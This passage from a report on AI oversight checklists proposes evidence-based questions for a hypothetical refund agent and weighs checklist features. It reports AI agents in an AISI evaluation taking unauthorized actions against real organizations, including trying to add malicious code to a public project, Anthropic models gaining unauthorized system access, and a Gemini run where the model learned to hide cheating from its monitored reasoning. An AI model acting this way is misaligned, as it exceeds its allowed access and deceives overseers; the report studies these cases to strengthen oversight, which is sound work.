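A later study, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), covered a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and image generators. It describes two problems for oversight. If a hospital requires doctors to use the warning system, the system may constrain the doctors who are supposed to make the final decision. When developers retrain a model or people start using it more widely, the existing safeguards can fail to keep up with the change.

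The researchers conducted these analyses themselves, and none of the three studies compared teams with and without STPA or checked whether a product changed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls the method labor-intensive and notes that it needs experts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that an AI company start with one or two people and one threat, and says that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough within a few weeks. A small company is unlikely to employ such a person, but it can still use STPA's list of four ways an action can fail to write better questions.

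### Six questions for the refund agent

The questions below are untested examples. Each requires something that a person can inspect.

| Question | Evidence to attach | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop refunds on a Saturday night, and when did that person last do it in a test? | Name, date of the last shutdown test, and number of payments that went out afterward | Nobody can stop the agent in time |
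| How much can the agent pay out before a person can step in? | Result of a test with many small refunds as well as one large one | The approval limit misses split refunds |
| How many requests does a reviewer get on a busy day, and how many planted errors did she catch last month? | Daily counts and test results | She approves requests without reading them |
| How do reviewers learn what the agent did, and when did someone last check that against another record? | Comparison of 50 log entries with the payment company's statement | The log is wrong or incomplete |
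| Who received the last test alert, and what did that person do? | Times of the alert and the response | The alarm goes to someone who has left |
| What has changed since the last shutdown test, and what did you test again? | Dated list of changes to the model, tools, access, workload and staff, with new results | The safeguards no longer fit the system |

Suppose a checklist asks the yes-or-no question "Can someone shut the agent down?" The engineers have connected the stop button to the chat window but not to the refund tool. The project lead has seen the button and answers "yes". If the checklist instead asks for the date of the last shutdown test, the lead has to either run a test or leave the answer blank, which a reviewer will notice. The test would show that pressing the button ends chats but doesn't stop the 40 refunds already in the queue.

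A team can answer "yes" to a checklist question honestly and still be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic explains in its account of the incidents that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anyone who relied on those instructions would have answered "yes" to "Is the environment cut off from the internet?" A better question would be "When did someone last try to reach the internet from inside the environment?"

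Collecting evidence takes time, and a shutdown test may interrupt real refunds for a few minutes. A team can also fake a date or test an easy case, but that requires a specific false or misleading claim, which someone else can check by repeating the test.

### Would the questions have helped in two real incidents?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents' cybersecurity skills. Its staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI's investigation has not found any resulting real-world harm.

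The question about changes fits this incident best. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A dated answer would have shown that the judgment had been made for weaker models.

The question about alerts might also have helped. The agents' actions took place between July 25 and 28, and AISI discovered them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. The shutdown question would probably not have exposed a problem, because staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. None of the six questions would have revealed that a misconfigured task had led some agents to believe they couldn't solve it within the rules.

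AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. It notes that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to respect its limits. A reviewer should therefore give more credit to a technical block than to an instruction, even though an instruction would be an easy fix to write on a form.

The other incident happened during training at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Developers can read this reasoning to check whether a model is cheating on its tasks, so penalizing its content can teach the model to leave out evidence of cheating.

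That seems to have happened in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, words related to cheating stayed about as common as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

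For the refund agent, the fourth question is whether reviewers' information matches an independent record. In Google's case, answering it would mean comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, which could have exposed the problem during the run. Google later measured the problem in essentially this way. The question about changes would have been less useful, because a team can't list an accidental change it doesn't know about. An automatic record of the training settings might show such a change.

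The six questions were written with hindsight, after both incidents, so it is unsurprising that some of them fit. AISI's staff might have answered the question about changes in June by writing that models with alignment training didn't behave this way, and then accepted the risk again. AISI notes that its settings were common in such evaluations, so a question that flagged this test would have flagged many others that went fine. A fairer check would be to give the questions and several old test plans to people who hadn't heard of the incidents, and count the false alarms as well as the problems found.

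### How strong the evidence is for each feature

A checklist with good questions can still fail if nobody acts on the answers. The table lists seven features that might help and the strongest kind of support for each. Experiment means that researchers made a planned comparison or test. Observation means that someone saw the feature, or the effects of lacking it, in real work. Argument means only that there are good reasons to expect the feature to help. None of the evidence comes from a card deck about oversight, and none of these experiments measured whether an AI product became safer.

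| Feature | Best support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete stories | Experiment | Someone has to write or check stories for each system |
| A named owner | Observation | The owner needs time and authority |
| A gate | Observation | Launches may slip, and teams have a reason to play down risks |
| An outside checker | Observation | Specialist time and access to confidential material |
| Repetition after changes | Observation | The team has to repeat tests and update its answers |
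| Few questions | Observation | The list leaves out some threats |
| Planted faults | Experiment for measuring what people miss, argument for making systems safer | Someone has to create realistic faults and remove them safely |

Stories have the best experimental support, although only for recognizing harms. Nahar and colleagues' sticky stories led practitioners to list about one more harm than ordinary stories did. People who had used *Farsight* also later listed more harms, while those who had used a written guide didn't improve. Tang and colleagues note that an incident in one field can reveal a way of failing that matters in another. The shop could use AISI's test as a story about an alarm that came days after the trouble started. However, a dramatic story could draw attention away from a more likely problem, such as a tired supervisor.

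The case for having a checklist name an owner comes largely from organizations that didn't have one. Very few of the 30 practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study said their organization had clearly assigned responsibility for harms. At New York City Cyber Command, where staff tracked urgent work on a shared board, most participants reported acting on their plans, but their supportive leaders may have been the reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a manager who can't understand or change a system isn't really in control of it, so naming an owner achieves little by itself.

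A weak answer can have consequences if the checklist is a gate that can delay or stop a project. Snap wrote a thorough assessment of its chatbot only after the ICO threatened to stop the chatbot's data processing. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' study also saw a required accessibility checklist delay releases that would previously have gone ahead. But making a checklist compulsory doesn't guarantee that it works. Ontario's mandate for surgical checklists brought no significant improvement. For the refund agent, passing a shutdown test would be a better condition for launch than completing a form, though the project lead would still have a reason to classify the agent as low-risk to avoid the test.

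Outside checkers often find what insiders miss or don't report. New York State's auditors found many more potential violations of the hiring law than the city had, and researchers watching videos saw surgical staff complete far fewer checklist items than the staff had recorded. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems and found new vulnerabilities. These results are good evidence that outsiders find more problems, but weaker evidence that companies then fix them. Three weeks of a specialist's time is too expensive for many teams. The shop could instead ask a developer from another project to repeat the shutdown test, which would cost less but be less independent.

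There is less evidence for repeating the checklist after changes. AISI's account is one case where failing to revisit a decision seems to have contributed to an incident. At Ericsson, teams that did more frequent security risk analysis handled risks more cost-effectively, but they also got more security resources. The argument for repeating the checklist is still strong, because a new model or a busier season can make an accurate answer wrong. A team can limit the work by repeating only the tests that a change affects, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that analysts can often reuse parts of earlier work. If people have to fill in the form every month even when nothing has changed, they will probably copy last month's answers.

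A short list seems sensible, though the experimental evidence for it is weak. In Braz and colleagues' code review experiment, a seven-item checklist did no detectably better than a 22-item one. Observational evidence gives more reason to keep the list short. The student teams using STRIDE missed most of the threats in a category with up to 20 entries, and surgical teams often skip about half of a much quicker list. But a short list leaves things out, and Widder and colleagues worry that coworkers will find it easier to dismiss whatever is missing. For instance, the six questions don't cover wrongly rejected customers, so a team using only those questions could overlook those customers.

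Planted faults can test both reviewers and decks. The shop could test its supervisor by adding a few false claims to her queue, blocked from payment, and counting how many she rejects. Seeing the results might also help her. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after being shown how their first three solutions had done. The study had no group without this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

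The supervisor could also use the results to estimate how often she misses errors, and the agent's measured error rate to estimate how many to expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30% of an AI system's drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookups. When they gave the true rate, every review involved at least one. The task was a simulation with invented costs, so staff in a real company may respond differently.

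To test a deck, the shop could plant faults in a practice diagram, such as an alarm that goes to a former employee, and ask three teams to find them with the cards. Three teams are too few to show that one deck is better than another. But if none of them notices the alarm, the deck probably needs a card about who receives alerts. If the teams do find the faults, the result is less informative, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites research suggesting that planted faults can make detection look better than it is.
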